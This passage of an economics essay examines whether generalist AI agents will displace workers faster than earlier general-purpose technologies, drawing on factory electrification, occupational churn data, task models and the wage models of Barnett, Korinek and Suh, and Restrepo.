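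Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1900. Electricity provided just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, about 45 years after the first factory installed an electric motor.

The delay was partly due to price, since cheap power from regional utilities did not arrive until about the First World War. But the bigger obstacle, in David and Wright's account, was that manufacturers already had working steam-era factories, and attaching a new motor to an old shaft saved too little to justify scrapping what they had. The large gains came from a new building, usually on one floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work and no heavy shafts overhead. One department could then change its equipment without stopping the others. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories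 in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, points to finance and infrastructure as reasons many did not electrify despite large gains.

When the gains came, they came quickly. These figures from Devine cover all American manufacturing and set 1879 at 100.

| Year | Hours worked | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 184 | 270 | 146 |
| 1909 | 256 | 426 | 167 |
| 1919 | 320 | 598 | 187 |
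| 1929 | 305 | 980 | 322 |
| 1948 | 405 | 1,806 | 446 |

Output per hour in manufacturing rose 72 percent between 1919 and 1929, almost as much as in the previous forty years. Output rose 64 percent, but hours worked fell 5 percent. Manufacturing had been using more labour for decades, and that growth stopped in the decade when electrification raised productivity. By 1948 manufacturing used about a third more hours than in 1929.

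Real hourly pay in industry was 50 to 70 percent higher in the 1920s than a decade earlier. But employers were short of labour just as they were electrifying, because the First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. David and Wright treat this shortage as a cause of higher wages largely separate from electrification. Employers also became choosier, looking for people who could adapt to a succession of routines and taking high school attendance as a sign that they could. Because labour was scarce, the 1920s are a poor guide to what a general-purpose technology does for wages when labour is plentiful.

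Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, explains the delay differently. Goldfarb studied urban transit, printing and paper making, and found that the long waits came from the technical difficulty of each application. Once engineers had a workable electric solution, firms generally adopted it quickly.

How quickly AI could replace workers depends largely on which explanation of the delay is right. Suppose a factory has 20 kinds of work, and its engineers mechanise two of them every three years. They finish after 30 years, and somebody who loses work after the first three years has 18 other kinds to try. An agent that could do all 20 would make those 30 years of design unnecessary. Most of the delay would disappear if design was the main obstacle, as Goldfarb argues, but much of it would remain if the main obstacle was rebuilding the factory.

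Both explanations are probably partly right, as the British experience suggests. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet its manufacturers had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright attribute this to a latecomer's ability to avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Much of the American delay was therefore time spent working out how to use motors. An AI system might be able to help firms work out how to use it.

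### Computers and the rules people could write down

A computer is more general than a motor because it can do anything that somebody has written a program for. In the 1970s many offices bought dedicated word processors, which were built only to produce documents. The makers supplied only their own software, so customers could not adapt the machines as their needs changed. Personal computers quickly replaced them in the mid-1980s, and an office could use the same computer for spreadsheets and slides. In a sense the computer could already do some neighbouring tasks, but a programmer had to write the software for each one and somebody else had to operate the computer.

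David and Wright think the computer's generality may have held productivity back, because firms bought a machine that was adequate for many purposes but not designed for any of their specific needs, and then had to pay staff to help people use it. Writing in 1999, they saw more promise in networks and in specialised devices such as supermarket scanners, which would have been a move back towards narrow automation.

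The need for a program also determined which workers lost tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace people in mental and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at solving non-routine problems and at complex communication. A payroll clerk's calculations follow rules that a programmer can write down. A good negotiator may know when to stop talking but be unable to turn that knowledge into instructions for a machine.

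Autor and colleagues estimated that such changes in tasks explained 30 to 40 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. More than half of the shift that they attributed to computers took place within occupations whose names stayed the same. For example, a secretary in 1998 may have done little of what a secretary did in 1970.

Under this theory, displaced workers could always look for tasks whose rules nobody could write down. Machine learning removed the need for written rules. A machine-learning system infers patterns from examples, so it can pick up skills that people have but cannot explain. For years most such systems were still narrow, and one that had learned to predict what a shopper would buy next could not read a contract. Large language models weakened this limit, since one model can read the contract, answer the shopper and write a program.

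### A century and a half of changing occupations

If general-purpose technologies transform work over decades, the change should be visible in the mix of jobs. Deming and colleagues measured it for the United States back to 1880. They sorted jobs into 20 groups, found each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade, and added up the changes without regard to sign. They call the total churn:

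churn = sum over all groups of |share at end − share at start|

Between 2012 and 2022, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. These changes added 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn. Because churn counts each shift twice, as one group's loss and another's gain, churn of 10 points means that 5 percent of employment has shifted between groups.

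The mix of occupations changed fastest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and the share in transport occupations fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars took over from railways. Professional and office jobs grew rapidly. The mix changed least between 1990 and 2017, a period that included the spread of the internet and a famous estimate that computers might soon replace nearly half of American jobs.

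High churn isn't necessarily bad for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks made up for almost all displacement in the period that includes the high-churn years after the Second World War, but not in the period that includes the low-churn decades after 1990. Churn, like the bank teller figures, tracks jobs rather than individual workers. It also leaves out the move to the city and any change in what a job involves.

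The period of low churn may now be over. Churn between 2010 and 2019 was lower than in almost any earlier decade, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022 or 2024, it was higher than at any time since the 1970s. Some of the increase comes from the longer periods, which give changes 12 or 14 years to build up, and some presumably comes from the pandemic. Retail sales jobs also fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, which Deming and colleagues link to online shops that use AI to recommend products and manage stock. Over the same decade, the number of stockers and order fillers grew by about a million, so this looks like the old pattern of automation moving workers from one task to another.

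Their best guess in 2024 was that AI would have broad effects like those of earlier general-purpose technologies, and that these would take decades, though they thought it was too early to forecast the details. As signs of this, they would look for heavy investment followed, after a delay, by faster productivity growth, and for a steady decline in exposed jobs. They expect the largest decline where demand for a product grows little as people get richer. But they describe AI as a technology for making predictions that people then use in their own work. That description fit the AI of 2024 better than it fits agents that do the work themselves, and it makes AI too easy to compare with electricity.

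### Is AI another electricity?

The best-known case for comparing AI with earlier technologies comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that they put AI in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of a method from the products that use it, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations adapt. There is a big gap between models and products, and he uses factory electrification as an example of how long adaptation can take.

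In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) test this view on the profession where AI has advanced furthest. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can vouch for. AI has taken over much of the coding. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 percent.

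A rough calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that writing code took 26 percent of the time needed for a release, which is within the range that Narayanan and Kapoor report from earlier studies. If writing becomes eight times as fast, a release takes 74 + 26/8, or about 77 percent of the old time, and the same team can make about 30 percent more releases. Even if writing took no time, the gain would be only 35 percent. But if agents made writing eight times as fast and also halved the other 74 percent, the team could make about two and a half times as many releases. The gap between code and releases shows that people are still the bottleneck, but not how long that will last.

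Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still be needed. They argue that once AI can make a decision reliably, every competitor can use it, so the valuable decisions become the harder ones that people still make. They also argue that someone has to answer for the result, and that society can use law and professional standards to require that this be a person. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine but leaves the lifting to it. The argument about accountability seems stronger than the one about decisions, because it does not depend on what AI can't do. But a law requiring a responsible person could be met with few people, just as a crane needs few operators for the amount it lifts.

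They also note that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation eliminated only one, elevator operator, although new technology made others obsolete. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an opinion piece from Marc Andreessen's investment firm a16z, goes further and uses electrification as evidence that higher productivity will increase demand for labour. Both arguments rely on machines that could not do the jobs workers moved into. Electric motors created work for salespeople and car workers partly because the motors could not sell or build cars on their own.

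In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A quite new kind of technology could also have gradual effects at first.

The best reason to think AI is different from earlier technologies is that it can do some of the adapting itself. People adapted electricity to each use by designing machines, and they adapted computers by writing programs, which is the work that coding agents have sped up most. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has reduced this step to almost nothing, so their evidence supports part of the view they oppose. If AI systems also learned to find new uses for themselves, redesign the work around them and check the results, they would no longer belong in the same class as steam, electricity and computers.

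| | Electricity | Personal computers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new use requires | A machine designed for it | A program written for it | Often only instructions, sometimes new software that an agent can help write |
| Who does the task | A machine and its operator | A program and its user | The agent, usually with a person supervising |
| What firms must change | Buildings and machinery | Records and office routines | Records, routines and ways of checking the agent's work |
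| What must be built first | Power stations and wiring | Computers and networks | Data centres, but mostly existing computers and networks at the workplace |

The first and last rows suggest faster change than in the past. A firm can try an agent without rebuilding its premises, and when a model gains a new skill, every customer can get it at once. The third row supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Supervising agents is also still a lot of work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one set of logs, which open-source developers chose to share, in which only 44 percent of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved changes.

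Part of the disagreement is about how AI improves. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the normal-technology view with "AI 2027", a scenario in which researchers develop superhuman AI in a laboratory, in relative isolation. On the normal-technology view, AI improves through repeated contact with real users, so slow adoption would also slow the technology. In the scenario, AI could learn to do almost any office job before most offices had changed at all. Workers might then see little change for years, as factory workers did before 1914, but the agents that eventually arrived could do many more of the jobs those workers might have moved to.

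## What changes when one system can learn the neighbouring tasks

Engineers had to design a separate machine for each use of steam or electricity, so displaced workers could move to tasks that no machine yet did. Amodei expects such moves to be harder with AI. In January 2026 he called it a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages, according to Fortune (2026), though he had moderated his position by May.

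A generalist AI agent could block workers' moves to other tasks in three ways. It might learn several neighbouring occupations at about the same time. It might take over new tasks soon after they appear. And companies might add copies of it faster than people can retrain.

### Losing every option at once

Suppose a laid-off worker could move to ten other occupations, each with a 10 percent chance of being automated. If automating each occupation takes a separate machine, and the machines succeed or fail independently, the chance that the worker loses all ten options is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If one system learns either all ten occupations or none, the chance is one in ten. The worker loses one option on average in both cases, so the exposure scores would be the same.

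Most of the time, the single system would look safer. The worker has a 65 percent chance of losing at least one option to the separate machines, but only a 10 percent chance of losing any to the single system. A few years without losses would therefore be weak evidence that the options were safe.

Both versions of this invented example are extreme, but even a small correlation greatly raises the risk of losing all ten occupations. If there is just a 1 percent chance that one system determines the outcome for all ten, that risk rises to about one in a thousand, which is ten million times the risk with independent machines.

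A machine that can do one job can often be adapted to similar ones, so automation has never affected each job independently. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) measures how much automation clusters in occupations that need similar skills. Fan compared the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills that occupations require, then used the AI model GPT-4o to assess whether traditional machines or AI could do each of 19,200 tasks. Traditional machines mostly threatened manual jobs, and AI mostly threatened cognitive ones.

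Fan explains the effect of clustering with four occupations of equal size, two cognitive and two manual. If machines take tasks from one of each, workers in both can move to the similar occupation next door. If the same amount of automation falls on both cognitive occupations, workers have to cross into manual work, where many of them are less productive. In Fan's model, the share of the lost demand that ends up as lower relative pay is

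1 / (1 + λ/σ)

where λ is how readily workers move to better-paid occupations and σ is how readily employers replace one task with another. As an illustration, let σ be 1. Let λ be 1.1 when workers must cross into a different kind of work, which is close to Fan's estimate, and three times as high when they can move next door. About 48 percent of the shock then reaches pay when automation is clustered, but only 23 percent when it is spread out.

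Using real data on occupations, Fan estimates that clustering cuts workers' mobility by about a third, and that workers recover only about 20 percent of their wage losses by changing occupation. Cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones, which should help office workers, but they transfer most easily to other cognitive jobs, which AI also threatens.

Traditional machines also affected clusters of similar jobs, so a generalist agent would differ mainly in how many occupations it affected. GPT-4o's assessments of what AI can do are a poor guide to that number.

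Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, instead used records of actual job changes between 2010 and 2017 to build a network of 464 American occupations. They then simulated about a decade of automation, keeping the total number of jobs constant so that any extra unemployment came from workers being unable to move into the vacant jobs. The limits on movement raised unemployment by about 29 percent compared with a labour market in which anyone could take any job, for example from 5 percent to about 6.5 percent.

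Two occupations with the same automation risk could have opposite outcomes. In *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), an earlier version of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' study, dispatchers and pharmacy aides both had a 72 percent chance of automation. Long-term unemployment rose 19 percent among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides, because automation affected their neighbouring occupations in the network differently. Childcare workers, whose own jobs had little direct risk of automation, could still face competition from people who had lost other jobs. The simulation leaves out wages, so it doesn't account for pay cuts that might help people get hired. But a system that learned a whole region of the network would leave more workers like the dispatchers, with worse prospects in neighbouring occupations.

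Being able to do many kinds of task isn't enough for an agent to replace a worker. Truth on the Market's *The Hype Cycle Meets Malpractice Law* says that AI can draft legal memos and build financial models, but that this is a long way from eliminating lawyers' and analysts' jobs. Suppose each piece of work has 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors. It finishes only 67 percent of the pieces without a mistake, so the employer needs somebody to check them all to find the faulty third. If agents make similar mistakes in every office job, the need for checking protects many occupations at once, but they could also lose that protection together if developers fix the common weakness.

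To measure how correlated automation is across neighbouring occupations, researchers would have to test successive AI systems on complete jobs in those occupations and see whether the systems meet an employer's standard in several at about the same time. They should give more weight to pairs of occupations that many workers move between. A high average score on a benchmark of many separate tasks would not show how correlated automation is.

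### How long people keep a new task

New occupations are no use to a displaced worker if machines take them over before she can learn one. The automation lag is the time between the appearance of a new task and the date when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. If new tasks appear at a steady rate, the share of all work that people do in them is roughly

share of work in new tasks = new tasks per year × automation lag

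Suppose that new tasks equal to 0.5 percent of all work appear each year. If people keep each one for 40 years, new tasks make up about 20 percent of work. If people keep them for only 4 years, the share is about 2 percent, even though new tasks appear just as fast.

The rate of 0.5 percent is plausible, though estimates vary. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of American labour in 1990, and that titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000. That is about 0.4 percent a year in the first decade and 1.1 percent in the second. The economist Jeffrey Lin's method puts new work at 8.2 percent in 1990 and 4.4 percent in 2000, so the two methods show opposite trends. The table applies the formula to a range of rates.

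| New tasks per year, as a share of all work | 40-year lag | 10-year lag | 4-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 16% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 1.1% | 44% | 11% | 4.4% |

Within this range, the lag matters more than the rate. With a 4-year lag, people could keep 20 percent of work in new tasks only if new tasks equal to 5 percent of all work appeared every year. That is more than four times the highest rate in the table.

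In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 work, people keep a stable share of income only if the creation of new tasks keeps pace with automation. A short lag also makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose machines take over old tasks equal to 0.5 percent of all work each year, and new tasks of the same size replace them. With a long lag, people gain as much work as they lose for decades. With a 4-year lag, from the fifth year machines also take over the new tasks that appeared four years earlier, so people lose 1 percent of all work each year and gain only 0.5 percent.

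Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue in *The Race between man and machine* that automation can encourage companies to invent new tasks for people. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces, and creating work for people becomes more profitable. They add that there is no guarantee this incentive is strong enough to restore the balance between automation and new tasks. A generalist agent would probably weaken it, because companies would have less reason to invent work for people if an agent could soon do that work for even less.

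Part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's case for optimism was that people would not be replaced as horses were, because "humans have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks". The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as engines took over their work. Kohler, in *Will we ever run out of new jobs?*, replies that the human advantage depends on how AI learns. Once AI can learn an unfamiliar task as quickly and cheaply as a person, the automation lag falls to zero. Until then, people keep an advantage wherever there is little data to train on. Kohler thought the AI of the GPT-4 era was weak at reasoning, which is no longer true of the best systems. But the automation lag depends mostly on how well AI can learn a new job from a few examples, which is a different ability from solving hard problems.

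*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how that head start could disappear. In the model, all work produces data that developers can use to train AI. People do a new task first because they need less data to learn it, but their work then produces the data that lets AI replace them. If the new task is similar enough to old ones, AI might do it from the start.

New tasks help workers more when they appear quickly. They add more work, and the tasks most similar to the newest one are also recent, so AI has less data to learn from. If new tasks appear slowly, AI has time to learn all the similar ones before the next arrives.

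It is unclear whether AI speeds up the creation of new tasks. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with employers, found that those who came to expect more automation also expected more new tasks. Their expectations are only weak evidence that the tasks will appear, and don't show that people will do them. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks for people appear, and about 60 percent if new tasks keep pace with automation. The simulation assumes the strength of task creation, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

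To measure the lag, researchers would need two dates for each new task. The first is when the task appears, which they could find in job advertisements or official lists of titles. The second is when an employer can get it done more cheaply by machine, including the cost of correcting mistakes. Researchers would also need to keep counting for many years. The large count of new titles in 2000 came 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers, so few new jobs in the first years of AI agents would be weak evidence that none were coming.

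### Copies and retraining

A person who learns a new trade adds one worker to it, but a company that has trained an AI system can run many copies. Farboodi and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between AI and earlier uses of data, since companies can copy a trained model within and across firms, and the data behind it doesn't wear out. *Myth* (2026), by the technology forecasting group RethinkX, claims that for the first time the supply of labour can grow as fast as people can build and train machines.

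Suppose an occupation has 10,000 vacancies. Colleges have 3,000 training places and the course takes a year, so after the first 12 months they produce 250 qualified people a month. A developer needs six months to train an AI system for the job, then adds the equivalent of 1,000 workers a month, at a cost employers will pay. All the vacancies are filled in a little over 15 months, only about 800 of them by people. The occupation was growing and displaced workers retrained for it, but most of them qualified after the vacancies had been filled.

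Like generalist agents, earlier automation could be copied. Factories could make thousands of identical power looms, and anybody could copy a payroll program. But making more looms did not automate the job a weaver moved to next.

Each copy also needs chips and electricity, so companies can add copies only as fast as they can get computing power. When Farboodi and colleagues hold the amount of computing equipment fixed, people keep a "fat tail" of tasks that machines could do but that would be a poor use of scarce equipment. Rapid progress in one field can also delay automation elsewhere. If AI becomes much more productive at programming, for example, companies may devote more of their computers to programming and leave other work to people for longer. But if companies in the model can keep adding equipment, machines take over every task within a finite time.

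Fan's work suggests that workers would lose more if automation spread faster. In a version of the model that follows workers over time, changing occupation offsets about half of their wage losses when automation spreads gradually. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, changing occupation would offset only about a third. These figures are higher than the earlier 20 percent because Fan used broader groups of occupations and a different method, so only the comparison between slow and fast change is useful here.

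AI could also help people retrain. *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (Han, 2026) argues that one person with AI tools can now do work that once took a team of specialists, and predicts that many people will create their own jobs. If AI tools cut the training course in the example from twelve months to three, the same 3,000 places could produce 1,000 qualified people a month, starting in the third month. People would then fill about 6,500 of the 10,000 vacancies instead of 800.

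Han offers little direct evidence for this beyond the growth of freelance work and online platforms such as YouTube and Substack. Easier entry can also lower pay, as it did for handloom weavers when almost anybody could take up weaving. An AI tool that lets a laid-off paralegal do bookkeeping also lets thousands of other people do it.

Economists often build their models on an assumption about how easily workers retrain. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, lets its users choose between workers who move instantly to any task that AI can't yet do and workers who never move at all. A more useful number would be the fraction of lost wages that displaced workers regain. A worker who loses a $50,000 job and finds one at $40,000 has regained 80 percent. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reports that this fraction has consistently been below 100 percent in past episodes of displacement. To tell whether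 copying has made things worse, researchers would have to check whether the fraction falls when AI spreads through an occupation faster than displaced workers can qualify for it.

### Susskind's shrinking set of tasks

The economist Daniel Susskind expects machines to leave people with less and less work, whether or not a single system does all of it. In *A World Without Work* (2026), a lecture at Gresham College, he describes "task encroachment", in which machines gradually but relentlessly take over tasks that only people could do before. He distrusts attempts to name tasks that machines will never do. He told Five Books that machines learned to do medical diagnosis, which economists once thought was safe. Cost can still slow the process. In *What will remain for people to do*, he gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people but cost too much to replace a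 cleaner.

As machines take over more tasks, they displace workers. Susskind argues that this also weakens the forces that used to create work for them. Higher productivity, a bigger economy and new products help workers only while people are better placed than machines to do the extra work. For example, a satnav makes a taxi driver more productive, but this stops helping the driver once the car can drive itself.

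Susskind uses chess as an example of a human-machine partnership that did not last. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov took comfort in "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. In an open tournament in 2005, such teams beat even the strongest computers. By 2017 AlphaZero had taught itself chess in a day and beaten the best chess program in a hundred games without a loss, and it was hard to see what a human partner could add. Most jobs have less precise rules and no clear winner, so partnerships in them may last longer. But Susskind is right that the success of human-machine teams today is weak evidence that people will still be useful partners to stronger machines.

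Susskind's economic evidence is less convincing. British farming produces about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British manufacturing produces about 150 percent more than in 1948 with 40 percent of the workers. But these figures cover single industries, and the people who left farming, or their children, found work elsewhere. He also cites research showing that industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a percent of American employment. That figure understates new work because it leaves out new jobs in old industries, such as a social media manager at a bank.

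Susskind expects what he calls frictional technological unemployment in the short and medium term, when there is enough work but people lack the skills for it, live in the wrong place, or don't want the jobs available. Later, there might not be enough work for everyone. He describes this outcome as "a withering" of demand for human labour, and considers it possible but not inevitable. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether growing demand, including demand for new products, still leads companies across the economy to hire people.

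### Could many narrow systems do the same?

Susskind's argument doesn't need a general machine. UnHerd's review of his book notes that he points to narrow systems that already do tasks people thought machines could never do. RethinkX goes further, arguing that a collection of narrow systems, some of them in robots, could displace most human labour even if nobody ever builds a general intelligence. It cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes extremely well and can do nothing else. RethinkX also expects people to operate robots remotely until the robots can work alone. This would displace local workers early on, though a person would still do part of the job.

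RethinkX is right that the number of displaced workers depends on which tasks machines do, regardless of how many systems do them. A thousand programs that each replace 1,000 people displace as many as one agent that replaces a million. But RethinkX mainly argues against the idea that machines need a conscious, human-like mind, and a generalist agent doesn't need one.

Narrow systems give displaced workers more time to move to other tasks, but how much more depends on how many teams are building the systems. Suppose 1,000 tasks each need a separate system that takes a team three years to build. Fifty teams would need 60 years to build them all, but 1,000 teams would need only three, which would leave a displaced worker little better off than if one general system had learned every task.

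AI coding agents could have the same effect as adding those teams. If an agent can build a reliable narrow program for each new task in a week, workers face nearly the same short delay before a task is automated as they would with an agent that did every task itself. The time and money needed to automate one more neighbouring task matter most to somebody looking for another job. Researchers could measure them by recording the engineering hours, training data and testing that each additional task requires. If these requirements fall quickly as more tasks are automated, narrow systems could automate neighbouring work almost as fast as a generalist agent.

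## What work and wages remain if AI can do every task

People might still have work even if AI could do every task people do, including each new one as soon as it appeared, because AI would not necessarily be the cheapest way to do all of them. Economists call such AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most who study it accept that people could find work alongside it, but they disagree about how much that work would pay.

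### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

The scarce resource was the foreman's time in the newspaper example of comparative advantage, but with AI it is computing power, or compute. In an invented example, an AI chip is far better than a person at producing both engineering designs and market reports.

| | Designs per hour | Reports per hour | Designs given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
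| AI chip | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The person gives up less to write a report than a chip does, so the person should write reports. If people can't write all the reports needed, chips write the rest, and a report sells for half a design. The person then earns the equivalent of half a design an hour, five times what designing would earn.

If chips become ten times faster at both tasks, the person still earns half a design an hour. But if chips become 50 times faster at reports alone, a report is worth a hundredth of a design. The person then earns more by switching to designing, but that pays a tenth of a design an hour, 80 percent less than they earned before.

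The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, a certain amount of compute creates $1,000 of value in an hour doing medicine and $2,000 doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor creates $200. Using the compute for medicine would forgo $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor, even though it is five times better at medicine. Smith thinks cheaper chips would not change this, because more AI makes society richer and richer people want more of what AI does best, so there would always be a more valuable use for the compute.

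Compute would always have some other use, but that use might not be worth much. If chips became so plentiful that an hour of AI medicine cost $5, a human doctor a fifth as good could charge about $1 an hour. Smith's conclusion about pay holds only if valuable uses for compute grow at least as fast as its supply.

When Smith republished the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. They depend on a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. Chip factories might provide one, since the cost of building them has doubled about every four years. Energy would not, because people need it too, and AI's owners could bid up its price until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. He also worries that comparative advantage could change too quickly.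 If AI took over medicine for ten years and then moved to more valuable work, the medical schools might have closed by the time people needed human doctors again.

### The horse analogy

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers could become less important and then be replaced, as farm horses were by tractors. Horses were replaced even though they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, because their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them. Smith explains that stables took up valuable city land, and looking after horses took human time that was worth more elsewhere. People still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer of them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses this example to argue that nothing in economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

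Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines that replace them and vote for a government that taxes those machines. In *Life after work*, an essay from a company that works on automation, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because they would live on other income. People with no savings and no vote would be closer to the position of horses.

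Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how wages could fall that far without violating comparative advantage. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. In a standard model of production, with land fixed, the wage is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute to output. As an illustration, let a be 0.6 and b be 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies the effective number of workers by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37 percent, and a 58 percent improvement in technology would cancel that out.

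Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. But he doubts that it can improve forever, since even 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would pull wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. AGI would remove that floor if it could do the same work on less energy than a person needs. In January 2025 Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

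### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Wages could also rise for a long time and then collapse, as Korinek and Suh (2024) show with a model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing when students look confused. They rank these tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. An automation frontier moves up the ranking as technology improves. Either people or machines can do the tasks below the frontier, but only people can do those above it.

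New jobs protect workers less in Korinek and Suh's model than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because Korinek and Suh think new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that people already did. Writing prompts for AI, for example, was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what one wanted, typing, reading the result and trying again. If machines can already do all of those tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

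Tasks in the model are complements, which means that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose an economy has ten units of machines and one unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, they provide 12.5 units of work per task, while people doing the other 20 percent provide only five. Labour is scarce and limits production, so employers pay a lot for it. When machines can do 91 percent of tasks, both kinds of task get about 11 units and labour is no longer scarce. If automation goes further, people return to tasks that machines also do and are paid what it would cost to use a machine instead.

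In this example, Korinek and Suh's formula implies that when tasks are very strong complements, wages rise to nearly seven times their original level by the time machines do about 83 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 percent, back to their original level, while there are still tasks that only people can do. A worker whose pay had risen with automation for decades would have had little reason to expect this fall.

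More machines can postpone the fall, because spreading more machines over the same tasks makes human work scarce again. Labour stays scarce as long as

machines per unit of labour > share of tasks automated / share not automated

The economy needs more than nine units of machines for each unit of labour when 90 percent of tasks are automated and more than 99 when 99 percent are, but no amount is enough when every task is automated.

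If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always be too complex to automate, and wages can rise forever as long as capital grows faster than the share of human-only tasks shrinks. If there is a limit, as the finite capacity of the human brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people have saved and invested. Korinek and Suh simulated four possibilities.

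| Scenario | Progress of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of human-only tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero | Rise by roughly 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
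| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but some very hard ones remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the last scenario, the old pattern would seem to have ended for most of a decade before it resumed, which may be longer than some workers can wait. Korinek and Suh also find, in a version of their model where workers differ in skill, that a shrinking group of "superstars" could earn more and more while automation devalued most other people's work.

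Scarce minerals or land make the outlook for workers worse. If 10 percent of income goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Automating research improves the outlook, because better technology raises what everybody earns. The model does not show which effect would be larger. According to *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek has also argued that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because the economy could not grow without people.

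### Restrepo's cap on wages

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, starts from the assumption that AI will be able to do every task and that compute will keep growing without limit. In the model that Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds on this, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

work = human labour + compute used / compute needed per unit of work

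If five chip-hours do the work of one human hour, for example, ten hours of human labour and 100 chip-hours together produce as much as 30 hours of human labour.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand without limit, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. He thinks this likely includes growing food, producing energy, transporting goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. People would still miss these things if there were fewer of them.

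In the long run AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people can continue to do it too. If some kind were left to people alone, its supply would be limited by the number of people, and the value of an extra hour would rise as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it. AI and people can do the same work even though comparative advantage suggests they should specialise in different things. When one trading partner is much bigger than the other, the bigger one has to produce both goods because the smaller one can't make enough of either.

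Once AI does some of every kind of work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves:

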